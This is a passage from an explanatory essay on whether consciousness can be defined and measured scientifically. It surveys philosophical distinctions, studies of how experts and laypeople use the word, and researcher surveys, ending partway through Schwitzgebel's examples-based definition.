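# Consciousness as a scientific concept: definition, replacement and measurement

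## What does "consciousness" mean, and what does science ask of a concept?

In everyday speech, "consciousness" can mean being awake, being aware of one's surroundings, or having experiences that feel a certain way, such as the taste of coffee. Psychologists, neuroscientists, doctors and philosophers all study it, but they have more than thirty theories of it and no agreed definition, according to Nash (2024) in *The Quest for a Unifying Definition and Taxonomy of Consciousness*. Some see the lack of a definition as a serious obstacle, because researchers who cannot say what they are looking for may not recognize it when they find it. Others reply that definitions tend to come late in a science and that a rough understanding is enough to begin with.

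Complaints that the word "consciousness" is vague are older than most theories of consciousness. In a 1962 textbook, the American psychologist George Miller called it "a word worn smooth by a million tongues". *Towards a Science of the Mind* (Feldman, 2018) quotes the passage, in which Miller went on to list what people call consciousness, depending on the figure of speech: a state, a substance, a process, a place, a by-product of matter, or even the only true reality. People remember the passage for the proposal that followed, which *Consciousness and Cautiousness* (Dehaene, 2005) quotes as "Maybe we should ban the word for a decade or two". Miller wanted the ban to last until psychologists had more precise terms for the several uses that the one word obscured.

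Miller did not follow the ban, as Dehaene points out, and neither did several other leading psychologists. Yet through the 1970s and 1980s, researchers rarely wrote "consciousness" in their papers, out of habit, even when they studied patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, or pictures shown too briefly for viewers to notice. They used narrower pairs of terms, such as implicit and explicit, or masked and unmasked. Dehaene sees slow and persistent progress in those years, but he also thinks that neglect of consciousness held psychology back for decades.

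The British psychologist Stuart Sutherland was ruder. Sutherland (1989), in *The international dictionary of psychology*, began the entry for consciousness in the usual way, as the having of perceptions, thoughts and feelings, and then took the definition back. The term, he wrote, is "impossible to define" except in words that nobody could follow without already knowing what consciousness is. The entry ends: "Nothing worth reading has been written on it." (The book also appeared as the *Macmillan Dictionary of Psychology*, the title under which Mollon, in *Psychology's Johnson*, reviewed it.)

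Writers often cite the two remarks together, but the objections differ. Miller thought the word had too many meanings, and that better terms would fix the problem. Sutherland's difficulty would remain even if each meaning had its own name, because somebody would still have to explain at least one of those names to a person who did not already understand it.

### Creature, transitive and state consciousness

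Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, distinguish three uses of the word. Creature consciousness belongs to a whole person or animal that is awake and responsive. A patient who comes round from an anaesthetic has regained it. Transitive consciousness is consciousness of something, as when a cook hears the kettle and is conscious of it. It is called transitive because "conscious of" takes an object.

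State consciousness is a property of particular perceptions, thoughts and feelings that distinguishes them from unconscious ones. A reader sees the words on a page consciously but works out their grammar unconsciously. Baars (1988) remarks in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* that even linguists who study syntax daily do not claim to be aware of themselves doing this. Rosenthal and Weisberg give the example of subliminal perception, in which a person registers a sight or sound without noticing it.

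State consciousness was the last of these to attract attention, because until late in the nineteenth century most theorists assumed that every mental state was conscious. Descartes held that nobody can have a thought without being aware of it at that moment. On that view, there is no difference between conscious and unconscious mental states to explain. In 1874 the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano still believed that all mental states are conscious, but he denied that an unconscious one would be a contradiction, which made it possible to ask how the two would differ. Most of the present controversy is about state consciousness.

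The three do not always occur together. A frog that is awake has creature consciousness, but Rosenthal and Weisberg allow that none of its mental states may be conscious. A dreamer is asleep but has experiences. Nash's example sentence, "the subject exhibited evidence of consciousness during a state of unconsciousness", sounds like nonsense, but it makes sense as a report about a dreamer if "consciousness" refers to mental states and "unconsciousness" to the sleeping person. Nash proposes a small c for the medical condition and a capital C for the philosophers' topic, but this distinction is too coarse because the philosophers' topic also covers more than one thing.

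### Phenomenal and access consciousness

In 1995 the American philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. For example, someone with a toothache can mention it, ring the dentist and chew on the other side. Phenomenal consciousness is how the toothache feels. Block held that no one could explain this second concept in "causal, functional, or intentional terms", that is, by saying what the state does or what it is about. Drayson (2015), in *The philosophy of phenomenal consciousness*, gives the example of migraine, where knowing the brain chemistry of an attack helps doctors ease the pain but does not tell anyone what a migraine feels like.

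The usual way of describing the felt side of consciousness comes from Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, who proposed in 1974 that a creature's mental states are conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism". The phrase is an idiom meaning that the organism has a point of view, not that its experience resembles something else. There is something it is like to see red, but presumably nothing it is like to be a piece of furniture. Nagel's best-known example is the bat, which finds its way by sonar. No human sense works like that, and Nagel argued that however much people studied the bat's physiology, they would not learn what its experience is like for the bat.

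Nagel concluded from this that no available physical theory gave a clue to how the subjective side could be explained. Using the phrase "what it's like" doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion. Rosenthal and Weisberg observe that people use the phrase in ordinary talk about all sorts of things, and that this use implies no theory about what science can or cannot explain. Researchers who expect a full explanation of consciousness can therefore use Nagel's words to pick out their subject and still reject his conclusion about it.

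Block insisted on the distinction between access and feeling to expose an error in reasoning, which blindsight illustrates. People with this condition, caused by damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet can point fairly accurately to objects there when asked to guess. They do not use this information unprompted. Some theorists concluded that the function of experience must be to let information guide action. Block replied that these patients lack both access and the feeling of seeing, so the case cannot show which loss explains why they don't use the information. The theorists' argument moves from a premise about access to a claim about feeling, and the switch is hard to spot because "consciousness" is used for both. Researchers still disagree about whether the feeling ever occurs without access.

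### Four complaints that need separate answers

When critics say that consciousness is badly defined, they may have any of four things in mind.

Miller complained that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous. Dewey (1906), in *The Terms 'Conscious' and 'Consciousness'*, had already used the Oxford dictionary to sort its senses, beginning with an obsolete one in which to be conscious was to share knowledge with somebody else. Nash counts more than twenty types of consciousness in the present literature, including "cosmic consciousness", and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, says that the word has become "a bit of a linguistic nightmare". Having several meanings need not do any harm, but those of "consciousness" are close enough to be easily confused, as the blindsight argument shows. *Why 'consciousness' means what it does* discusses an argument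 that uses "rock" as an example of harmless ambiguity. The word can mean a kind of music, a mass of stone or a sweet, and nobody worries that geologists will mix these up, but its meanings are much further apart than those of "consciousness". Authors can avoid confusion by saying which meaning of "consciousness" they intend and keeping to it. Surveys are needed to find out how much people really differ in their use of the word.

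Sutherland's complaint was that definitions of consciousness are circular. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* found that most of the articles it analysed defined consciousness using four terms, "(subjective) experience", "information", "processes" and "(mental) state", and that it was hard to find a clear account of what "experience" excludes. Nash illustrates the circularity by putting the sentence "consciousness is conscious awareness" through a translation program, which gives the French "la conscience est une conscience consciente". A circular definition is useless to someone who lacks the concept, but that does not make the concept empty, since Sutherland's readers knew what the entry was about. The complaint could be answered by pointing to examples or by tying consciousness to something that can be described independently.

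Some philosophers think that only the first of those can ever succeed. Rosenthal and Weisberg call these philosophers' concept of consciousness "inscrutable", meaning that it rules out from the start any explanation except in rough synonyms. Support for it comes mainly from introspection and from thought experiments, such as imagining an atom-for-atom copy of a person that has no experience. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that introspection can be mistaken, and that intuitions about a finished science mostly reflect what people do not yet know. This weakens the case for treating the circle as permanent, but it does not show how to escape it.

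A word with a single clear meaning can still be vague. "Asleep" is not ambiguous, but there is no exact moment at which a person falls asleep. Baars lists fleeting images and experiences at the edge of attention as cases where it may be hard to decide whether an event is conscious. The same doubt arises about whole people, such as patients under light anaesthesia, and about kinds of animal, such as octopuses and worms. To deal with this vagueness, researchers would need enough clear cases on both sides to study, and would also have to say whether the cases in between are truly unsettled or only hard to investigate.

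Finally, different measures can give conflicting results. When a blindsight patient is asked to point, the result suggests sight, but the patient reports seeing nothing. The pointing task is an objective measure, which scores performance, and the report is a subjective one, which records what the person says about the experience. The choice between them can change a finding. Dehaene cites an experiment on masked priming, in which a hidden word affects the response to a later one. The results could change dramatically when the experimenters separated the people who had noticed some of the hidden words from those who had not. At the time, many papers on the subject did not measure awareness at all.

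Drayson argues that a reliable marker of pain cannot be the pain itself. A doctor infers a patient's pain from reports, injuries and brain activity, whereas the patient does not infer it at all, so on this argument the markers are only evidence of the pain. An independent reason to trust one measure for a given purpose would answer the complaint about measures. Ideally, that reason would be a theory that explains why the measures give different results.

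Answering one complaint about the word can leave the others unanswered. Feldman objects to its "dozens of meanings", puts it on a list of words to avoid, and recommends "subjective experience" instead. This reduces the ambiguity, but "experience" is one of the words in Sutherland's circle, and the new term does not help decide whether octopuses are conscious or which test to believe. Defining consciousness by a test breaks the circle and can draw a sharp line, but it leaves open whether the test picks out what people were asking about.

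### What a scientific concept needs

A science needs to be able to tell some instances of what it studies from some non-instances. *Cognitive views of consciousness* argues that researchers can study something only if they can treat it as a variable. The idea of gravity would have been useless to Newton if he had been unable to imagine its absence, and researchers can likewise study consciousness experimentally once they have unconscious events to compare with conscious ones.

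Baars built a method on such contrasts, using strict criteria for both conscious and unconscious events. He counted an event as conscious if people could report it and the experimenter could check the report independently. He counted it as unconscious if there was strong evidence that it took place, but people could not report it even in the best conditions. He put off the disputed cases in between, including blindsight and subliminal perception, until a theory built on the clear cases could help with them. His model was Newton, who studied prisms before harder cases such as colour filters.

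The method shows how much researchers can do without settling what consciousness ultimately is. It also shows that a concept can be scientifically respectable without referring to something directly observable. For a long time scientists could only infer that atoms and genes existed, and Baars treats conscious experience the same way. He does require such concepts to have a place in an explicit theory and operational definitions, which specify the test for whether they apply. The weakness of his method is that its sorting relies on reports. A report is a use of information, so it directly establishes only access. It establishes the felt side only if feeling and the ability to report it go together, which Block's distinction puts in question.

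Defenders of starting research before settling on a definition cite older sciences. People knew water as the stuff of rivers and rain for thousands of years before chemists in the 1780s worked out that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. The modern definition came from that research, and nobody could have written it at the outset. Physicists measured temperature well before they could say that it reflects the motion of molecules, and they had to establish the reliability of their thermometers as they went. In both cases, a rough everyday understanding was enough to identify what to study, and research then corrected that understanding. People learned that steam and ice are the same substance as liquid water, and that a metal railing can feel colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

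Life, by contrast, has never had an agreed definition, and biologists stopped needing one. Francis Crick, who shared in the discovery of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 1998 that biologists no longer worry whether a seed or a virus is "alive", and ask instead how it evolved, how it develops and what it can do (reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Crick & Koch quotes*, 2009). Crick and Koch expected the word "consciousness" to survive, similarly, only in loose use.

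These precedents show that research can begin without a definition, but they do not guarantee that it will succeed. Feldman's examples of failed scientific ideas include the ether and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Those chemists had clear cases of burning and a working vocabulary, but phlogiston did not exist. The comparison with water is also limited, because two chemists can test the same glass of water but two people cannot inspect the same toothache. The comparison with life is limited too, because the questions that replaced "is it alive?" are all about what organisms do and how they came to do it. Whether a similar list of questions about the mind would leave out its felt side is still in dispute.

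### Crick and Koch's postponement

Crick and Koch (1990) had acted on this view of definitions some years earlier, when many neuroscientists still avoided the subject. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, they proposed to look for the neural basis of consciousness without a precise definition. They wrote that everyone has a rough idea of what the word means, and that until the problem was better understood, a formal definition was likely to be "either misleading or overly restrictive, or both".

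They also postponed self-consciousness and the questions of what consciousness is for, whether octopuses or fruit flies have it, and whether one person's red is the same as another's. The remaining question was how the active brain processes that go with consciousness at any moment differ from those that do not. They chose to study this through visual awareness, which they called "a somewhat arbitrary personal choice", though they had practical reasons. The visual system is fairly similar in humans and other primates, and many experiments had already been done on it.

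Their answer was that neurons responding to the same object fire in step, at roughly 40 to 70 cycles a second, and so bring the object into short-term memory. By 1998 they called themselves agnostic about whether such rhythms mattered to conscious perception, and by 2003 they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient for it. This is decent evidence for the policy of postponement, because researchers using a concept too confused for science should not have been able to find out that they were wrong.

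Still, Crick and Koch's choice to study visual awareness partly defined what they meant by consciousness. They tied visual awareness to attention and short-term memory, which make information available for use, so their hypothesis was mainly about something close to access. They set aside the question of how one person's red compares with another's, but insisted that an adequate theory should explain how people see colour at all. They also assumed, tentatively, that seeing, pain and the other forms of consciousness share one basic mechanism or a few. Their plan depends heavily on that assumption. If pain works in some other way, a complete theory of visual awareness will not explain it, and the rough idea of consciousness that everyone was supposed to have will have covered more than one thing.

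## Do people who use the word mean the same thing?

Miller's complaint that "consciousness" has too many meanings is a claim about how people use the word, so researchers can check it. They have collected definitions from print, interviewed academics, told members of the public stories about robots, compared languages and polled attendees of consciousness conferences.

### Forty meanings in print

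In 2009 Ram Vimal published an overview in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* of forty meanings that authors had given to the word "consciousness". He collected them from the literature and recent online discussions, and did not think the list was complete. He sorted the meanings by whether they were mainly about function (what consciousness does) or mainly about experience, which roughly matches Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. Some of the meanings overlapped, and others seemed to exclude one another. Vimal thought a single definition that did not depend on a theory was unlikely, and he advised authors to say each time which aspect of consciousness they meant.

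Vimal's list of forty meanings makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Vimal observed that most of the entries express an author's view about what consciousness is based on, or about which of its contents matter. People can hold different views about a thing and still use its name in the same way, as when one person thinks lightning is an electrical discharge and another thinks it is a god's anger. Such a list also gives eccentric usages the same weight as standard ones.

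The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* has a similar limitation. Its raters recorded a definition only if it was linked to the theory the article presented, so the definitions were likely to vary as much as the theories did. According to *Steps forward to synthetic consciousness measurement*, the review covered 85 articles and 29 theories, and found 21 terms for consciousness or its subcategories.

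### Critch's interviews

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, had about thirty conversations about consciousness between 2008 and 2018, mostly during his doctorate. They usually lasted one to three hours, and most of the people were academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics who had shown an interest in discussing the subject. He first asked "Are you conscious?" and set aside the three or so who said no or did not know. The others said yes, and when he asked how they could tell, they said that they just could. He then asked them to attend to whatever they had detected and describe it.

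When people answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", Critch pressed them to describe the parts of the process and how they were connected, in enough detail that he could in principle write a program to check whether another mind or object had the process. He often needed two to five attempts to get such an answer, and he remembers seventeen kinds of answer.

| What the person described as consciousness | People (approximate) |
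|---|---|
| Introspection, with parts of the mind examining other parts | 3 |
| A sense that one's life has a purpose | 3 |
| Experience hanging together as a whole | 2 |
| Feeling the bodily and mental sides of an emotion at once | 2 |
| Plain bodily feelings such as hunger and tiredness | 2 |
| Pleasure and pain | 2 |
| Perceiving one's own perception | 2 |
| Awareness of one's own awareness | 2 |
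| Sensing that words and mental images refer to real things | 2 |
| Sensing where one's body and limbs are | 2 |
| The feeling of being awake | 2 |
| Alertness, which one can raise at will | 2 |
| Noticing that one's mind is distinct from all others | 2 |
| Sensing that one's mind is located behind the eyes | 1 or 2 |
| Sensing which mental processes are one's own | 1 |
| Remembering the laying down of one's memories | 1 |
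| Balance, or sensing which way is up | 1 |

Critch never intended to publish the answers he collected. He took few notes, reported the answers from memory, and suspects that he remembers best the ones he heard more than once. He is mainly confident that people had many different mental processes in mind and that most of them did not realise it. When he told them what others had said, more than four in five seemed surprised.

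Critch remembers everyone he interviewed saying that consciousness was valuable, except the person who described balance. He concluded that people learn to use the word for whatever they find inside themselves and value for its own sake. They therefore agree that conscious beings deserve protection, although they would not all agree on which beings those are. Critch calls a group held together in this way a "conflationary alliance". It is larger than any group that would form around one precise meaning, and it would break up if its members had to say exactly what they wanted to protect. He thinks such alliances resist clarification, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit.

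To illustrate the resistance, Critch imagines a woman eating pork whose companion objects that pigs are conscious. She replies that there is no scientific consensus on what consciousness is, and keeps eating. The example is plausible but invented, and the interviews contain no evidence of people resisting a definition. His subjects talked for hours about what they meant. One could test the idea by asking people whether conscious beings deserve protection, then giving them one of the precise meanings and seeing whether their support falls.

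The main objection to Critch's interviews is that he did not accept "awareness" and "experience" as answers, though his critics consider them the shortest and most neutral ways of saying what consciousness is. Somebody who says that there is something it is like to be them has said what they mean by the word. If an interviewer then insists on hearing how it works, they have to guess at a mechanism, so it is not surprising that thirty people guessed differently. Before the discovery of atoms, people would have given equally varied answers about what matter is made of, though they would all have been talking about matter.

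Critch replied that the answers were too coherent to be guesses. They seemed to describe real processes in people's minds, and he saw no reason to suppose that everyone was failing to describe some further thing. He also said that his method assumes consciousness is a physical process in the brain. One critic accepted that assumption but rejected the conclusion, because people can use a word to refer to an experience without knowing anything about the process that produces it. The critic said the word would refer to the same experiences even if consciousness turned out to run on a bunch of grapes.

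The objection is strong. The interviews show that intelligent people describe consciousness very differently when they have to describe its structure, which matters to anyone who relies on introspection to find out how it works. We don't know whether the same people would have agreed on a simpler description, because the method ruled that answer out. Some of the seventeen answers are also compatible, since a person can be awake, in pain and aware of being both. But the two people who described being awake came close to describing creature consciousness, which is a different meaning of the word.

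### Do non-philosophers have the concept?

Philosophers often defend the phrase "something it is like" by saying that everyone already knows what it refers to. Philip Goff, for example, says almost everybody believes there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, calls this the obviousness claim. If it is true, Sutherland's circle is only a minor problem.

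Researchers cannot test the claim just by asking people about consciousness, because few people use the word in the relevant sense. Carmel and Sprevak gave examples of supposedly everyday talk about "conscious experience", to which Reuter replies in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, "People do not talk like that. Philosophers talk like that." In a large collection of American English, "consciousness" occurs about 21,000 times, but about 13,000 of those are from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others mean being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations involving children and adolescents, Reuter found one use, by a nine-year-old reading aloud about a sick rabbit, whereas children said "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times.

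Replacing "consciousness" with "experience" does not provide a shared meaning, because different groups use "experience" differently too. Sytsma and Fischer (2023) studied its use in non-academic, academic and philosophical writing. In non-academic writing it mostly refers to knowledge or the source of knowledge, as in "ten years' experience", or to public events. Uses that refer to mental states were a majority only in the philosophy of mind, not in philosophy as a whole.

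Researchers have therefore looked for the concept indirectly. They ask people whether a creature or object could have particular states, such as pain, hunger or seeing a colour, and check whether people group these states as philosophers do. Early results suggested that they might. In a 2007 study, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked more than 1,200 people to compare pairs, such as a frog and a fetus, on capacities such as feeling hunger. The answers fell into two groups, one for feelings and one for thinking and planning. Knobe and Prinz found in 2008 that people thought it natural to say that a company "regrets" a decision (6.1 on a scale of 1 to 7) but not that it "feels regret" (2.8). They took this as a sign that people distinguish felt states from other states. Arico later found that the word "feeling" made no difference once the sentences were properly matched, and that people's answers depended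 on whether the sentence said what the company was upset about.

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery 2009, published 2010) added colour perception to the test. Participants read about either a human or a simple robot that looked nothing like a person. In one story, the robot had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door, and it succeeded. In the other, the red box gave the robot an electric shock, and the robot did not try to move it again. Participants then rated whether the robot saw red, or whether it felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

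Philosophers count seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so anyone with their concept should say that a simple robot does neither. Participants with philosophical training tended to say that the robot did not see red (average rating 3.48). Those without it tended to say that the robot saw red (5.15) but did not feel pain (2.54). Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept, and suggested that they group mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma has since given up that suggestion, and now thinks that people regard colours as belonging to objects and pains to injured parts of the body. In a related study, 70 per cent of participants said that a wounded soldier who notices nothing until the battle is over has a pain that he does not feel.

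The robot result has been replicated, including in a project that re-ran forty studies in experimental philosophy, but whether it supports the conclusion is disputed. The most common objection is that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a red experience, or only being able to tell red things from others, which a robot with a camera can do. If participants took the question in the second sense, we can't tell from their answers whether they have a concept of experience.

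Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by letting participants tick any of several statements, including that the robot "detected green" and that it "saw green". Only 28 per cent ticked "saw". In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma noticed that something was wrong with the test, because only 57 per cent said that a human student who did the same task had seen green. The groups were small (25 people for the robot), the options always came in the same order, and some mentioned a box while others mentioned only a colour. When Sytsma repeated the test with 90 people, 42 per cent said the robot saw the colour. When he also made the wording consistent, slightly more than half did. This removes most of the evidence for the objection, but participants were still about evenly divided over whether the robot saw the colour.

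In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir instead asked whether the robot "experienced red", and the answers were much the same as before. This does not settle the matter, because Sytsma and Fischer's own study of the word shows that ordinary people usually do not use "experience" for what goes on in the mind. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), Peressini explained to participants that an "experiencer" is something that it is like something to be, and found that they had a notion of felt qualities, though a physical one. Wyrwa discounts this finding because the participants may only have been applying a concept they had just learned.

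Wyrwa himself criticizes the studies for examining too few kinds of mental state. Seeing red and feeling pain have much in common besides being felt, such as being automatic and carrying information that may help a creature survive. To find out whether people group states by their felt quality, researchers would need to include sensations, emotions, perceptions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, along with mental states that are not felt. None of the sixteen papers Wyrwa checked covered the full range. He concludes that the question is still open, and the evidence supports him.

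Some evidence suggests that when people's attention is on the mind, they group mental states as philosophers do. Reuter notes that people class seeing colours with thinking and remembering, but class dreaming and vivid imagining with pain and other feelings. This may be because people easily treat a box's colour as a fact about the box, while a colour in a dream belongs to no real object. If so, the robot story drew people's attention to the object instead of the mind.

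Other studies test whether people find consciousness mysterious. Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked about pain, and 81 per cent of participants agreed that brain activity fully explains it. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) used the same questions for consciousness and digestion. People generally judged digestion to be physical but were divided over consciousness. The results may differ because pain is a fairly clear subject, while people who believe in an immortal soul may have had the soul in mind when they answered about "consciousness".

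*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* points out that scientific studies depend on people's intuitions about consciousness. A volunteer asked whether a picture was "consciously seen" must understand the phrase as the experimenter does, and Wyrwa observes that nobody has good evidence that volunteers do.

### Languages without the word

Some languages may have no word for "consciousness" in the philosophers' sense. The Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in her 1988 paper *Yìshì, duh, um, and consciousness* that neither Chinese nor Croatian has a word with the same range of meaning as the English one. The first three words of the title are Chinese and Croatian terms that a translator might try. She argued that ancient Greek had no such word either, although the Greeks wrote a great deal about the mind. If so many people could think about mental life without the concept, she saw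 little reason to believe that psychology needed it.

Scholars of Greek philosophy disagree about whether Aristotle had a concept of consciousness. The philosophers D. W. Hamlyn and Richard Rorty, like Wilkes, doubted that he did, while Charles Kahn, W. F. R. Hardie and Deborah Modrak thought that he did. Victor Caston has since argued that Aristotle's account of our awareness of our own perceiving is close to the modern idea. *Consciousness* (2004), the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, leaves the question unsettled.

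Even if the premise is correct, the conclusion does not follow. Ancient Greek had no word for oxygen, but the Greeks still breathed it. Wilkes could answer that philosophers, who don't call oxygen obvious, do say that consciousness is obvious to anyone who has it, and people would be expected to name something so obvious. The missing word is therefore some evidence against the obviousness claim, but it is weak, because languages often have words for particular things and none for the class they belong to. People can talk about pains, tastes and colours without a word that covers them all.

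Recent comparisons between languages have had mixed results. Reuter cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who argues that "experience" in its English sense is a construct of English and not a basic human concept. But studies of pain have found no major differences between English and Korean speakers. Liu and Klein argue that Mandarin cannot express a philosophical puzzle about whether a pain in a finger is also in the mouth when the finger is in the mouth. Nie disagrees. Most of this work concerns pain, so it provides little evidence about whether speakers of these languages share a general notion of felt experience.

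### What researchers say they mean

In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues questioned people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, the field's main society. They received 307 responses and analysed 166, leaving out people who had not attended, had answered twice or did not study consciousness. The analysed responses covered roughly 37 per cent of attendees in 2018 and 16 per cent in 2019. The survey counted a view as a consensus only if more than 75 per cent took the same side.

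None of the questions about definition reached that level. About 61 per cent thought that people have phenomenal content beyond what they can access, the point on which Block's distinction depends. About 35 per cent thought that consciousness requires higher-order states, which are mental states about one's own mental states. A third believed in a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious processing, a view more common among senior researchers than junior ones.

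These figures could reflect differences in what respondents believe or in what they mean by the words. Francken and colleagues did not define phenomenal or access consciousness, because researchers commonly use both terms. A respondent who denied that there is experience without access may have thought that the brain does not work that way, or may have used "experience" to mean something that includes access, and the survey could not distinguish the two. It asked respondents to consider only what people are conscious of, not how awake they are, but Francken and colleagues could not check whether they did.

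More recently, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned people at two conferences in 2025 for *A survey of views about infant consciousness*. They told respondents that "consciousness" always meant phenomenal consciousness, explaining this with Nagel's phrase. The 247 respondents still disagreed about which groups have at least some conscious members. Ninety-nine per cent chose adult humans and 92 per cent cats, but only 74 per cent chose fish, 48 per cent flies, 41 per cent worms and 21 per cent plants. Six per cent chose current AI systems and 39 per cent future ones. Global workspace theory was the most popular theory, with 39 per cent support.

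Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also found that opinions had shifted. In 2018–19, 60 per cent of surveyed attendees at the association's meetings said that fish are conscious, and 26 per cent said that worms are. In 2025 the figures were 76 and 46 per cent. The questions were not identical, and both surveys relied on volunteers from a small, mostly Western group of academics. At the 2025 meeting, 153 of 775 registered participants replied.

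If ambiguity were the main cause of disagreement, a stated definition should have removed much of it. Researchers who had all read the same definition still gave very different answers about flies, which suggests that they also disagree about the facts, though they may have interpreted the definition differently. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* observes that almost every publication in the field introduces its subject with Nagel's phrase, the "hard problem" (the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with experience at all), or both. The paper suggests that this agreement may be "merely linguistic", because those who use the phrase disagree widely about what it means.

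### From different usage to different things

The evidence about usage supports Miller's complaint, and it also shows that people often do not notice when others mean something else by the word. Distinguishing the meanings is enough to fix this. Suppose one of the people Critch spoke to says that a dreamless sleeper is not conscious, and another says that a newborn baby is not. The first can explain that she meant being awake, and the second that he meant examining one's own thoughts. Both claims are then clear, and they can argue about whichever one interests them.

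A word with several meanings may name something real under each of them, and Critch thought that nearly all the processes people described to him almost certainly exist. His interviews are evidence that "consciousness" names too many things. Counting its meanings cannot show that it names nothing. A critic would have to show that what people mean by it does not exist, as chemists did for phlogiston.

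People who describe something differently may still be referring to the same thing. Patients with the same illness may describe it to a doctor in quite different ways, and one person may call two different illnesses "flu". To find out whether people mean the same thing by a word, researchers have to look at which cases people apply it to, and ask whether those people would change their minds if they learned more about a case. The robot studies came closer to this than the interviews did, because they asked people to judge a case rather than give a description.

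Distinctions help less when people already use the same one but may understand it differently. Two researchers can both say that they study what it is like to see red, and both explain the phrase as "subjective experience", without finding out whether they agree. To find out, they would have to compare their judgments about particular cases, such as whether a person still feels a headache that they forget while watching a film.

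## Can consciousness be defined by pointing to examples?

Sutherland's complaint about circular definitions also applies to philosophers' terms. Philosophers explain "qualia", felt qualities such as the look of red, by "what it is like" to have an experience, and "what it is like" by "subjective experience" or "awareness". Ned Block offered, only half in jest, Louis Armstrong's line about jazz: "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get to know." The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes it in his blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), where he tries to give a better answer.

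Schwitzgebel described the difficulty in an earlier post, *defining consciousness* (2008). A common way to define a word is to break its meaning into simpler parts, as in defining a triangle as a closed flat figure with three sides. He thinks consciousness is too basic a concept for this. His 2016 paper, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, adds that even if the concept did have parts, naming them now would mean taking sides against researchers who reject that analysis. Defining consciousness by what it does, as one defines a heart as the organ that pumps blood, raises a similar problem, because researchers disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. Defining it with near-synonyms is circular.

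People often use examples without calling them a definition. A guest on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2023), for instance, offered Nagel's phrase as a definition and added that being a table or a chair doesn't feel like anything.

### Does the circle have to stay closed?

Philosophers with what Rosenthal and Weisberg call an inscrutable concept of consciousness think that nobody could ever explain consciousness without circularity. A scrutable concept does not by definition exclude an explanation in other terms, but a person can adopt it without believing that such an explanation exists.

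The choice limits the theories a person can then hold. Someone who begins with an inscrutable concept can't explain consciousness, and can only say where, if anywhere, it fits in the world. Dualists say that it involves something non-physical. Panpsychists say that the basic constituents of matter have an element of consciousness. Other philosophers identify consciousness with a brain process but deny that anyone could explain why the two are the same. Illusionists take the remaining option and say that nothing in the world fits the concept.

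Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that nobody has justified making inscrutability part of the definition. Besides thought experiments, its defenders appeal to "revelation", the idea that a person in pain learns the whole essence of pain. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that people may know their pain by its hurting, but say it doesn't follow that the hurting shows what pain ultimately is. The philosopher Joseph Levine appeals to introspection more carefully. He observes that experiences strike us as substantial and definite, not as the relations between other things that theories of mental function describe. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that, from the inside, a process may seem quite different from what it is.

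They also compare consciousness with water. Many people feel that no account of neurons could ever make sense of how neurons produce experience. If that feeling were a problem for science, water would pose an equal problem, because nobody ignorant of chemistry could see how it could be a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists developed a theory that explained and predicted what water does, without trying to satisfy the intuition, and people stopped finding the idea strange. Levine thinks consciousness is different, because even someone with a complete physical theory could still sensibly ask why those processes are conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg distrust this intuition, as they do other intuitions about a finished science.

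The comparison gives a good reason not to define consciousness as something science cannot explain, though it does not show that science will explain it. Those who believe science cannot explain consciousness can still argue for that as a conclusion, in the same discussion as those who doubt it. Researchers can also prejudge the matter the other way, by defining consciousness as a particular mechanism, such as the broadcasting of information to many parts of the brain.

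### Schwitzgebel's examples

Schwitzgebel wanted a definition that avoided a dilemma posed by the philosopher Keith Frankish, the leading defender of illusionism. If philosophers mean something grand by "phenomenal consciousness", such as non-physical states about which nobody can be mistaken, it probably does not exist. If they mean something modest, such as a tendency to make certain judgments, it exists but is no longer what they set out to defend.

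Schwitzgebel's definition begins with cases he expects everyone to accept. Some are sensory, such as the sight of black text on a white page, the hum of a computer fan, or the coloured patterns seen when pressing the palms against closed eyes. Others are imagined at will, such as the sight of the Eiffel Tower or the tune of "Happy Birthday". He adds vivid emotions, such as sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and conscious thoughts and desires, such as a craving for dessert. He also includes dreams, although a dreamer is unconscious in another sense, and the same kinds of state in other people.

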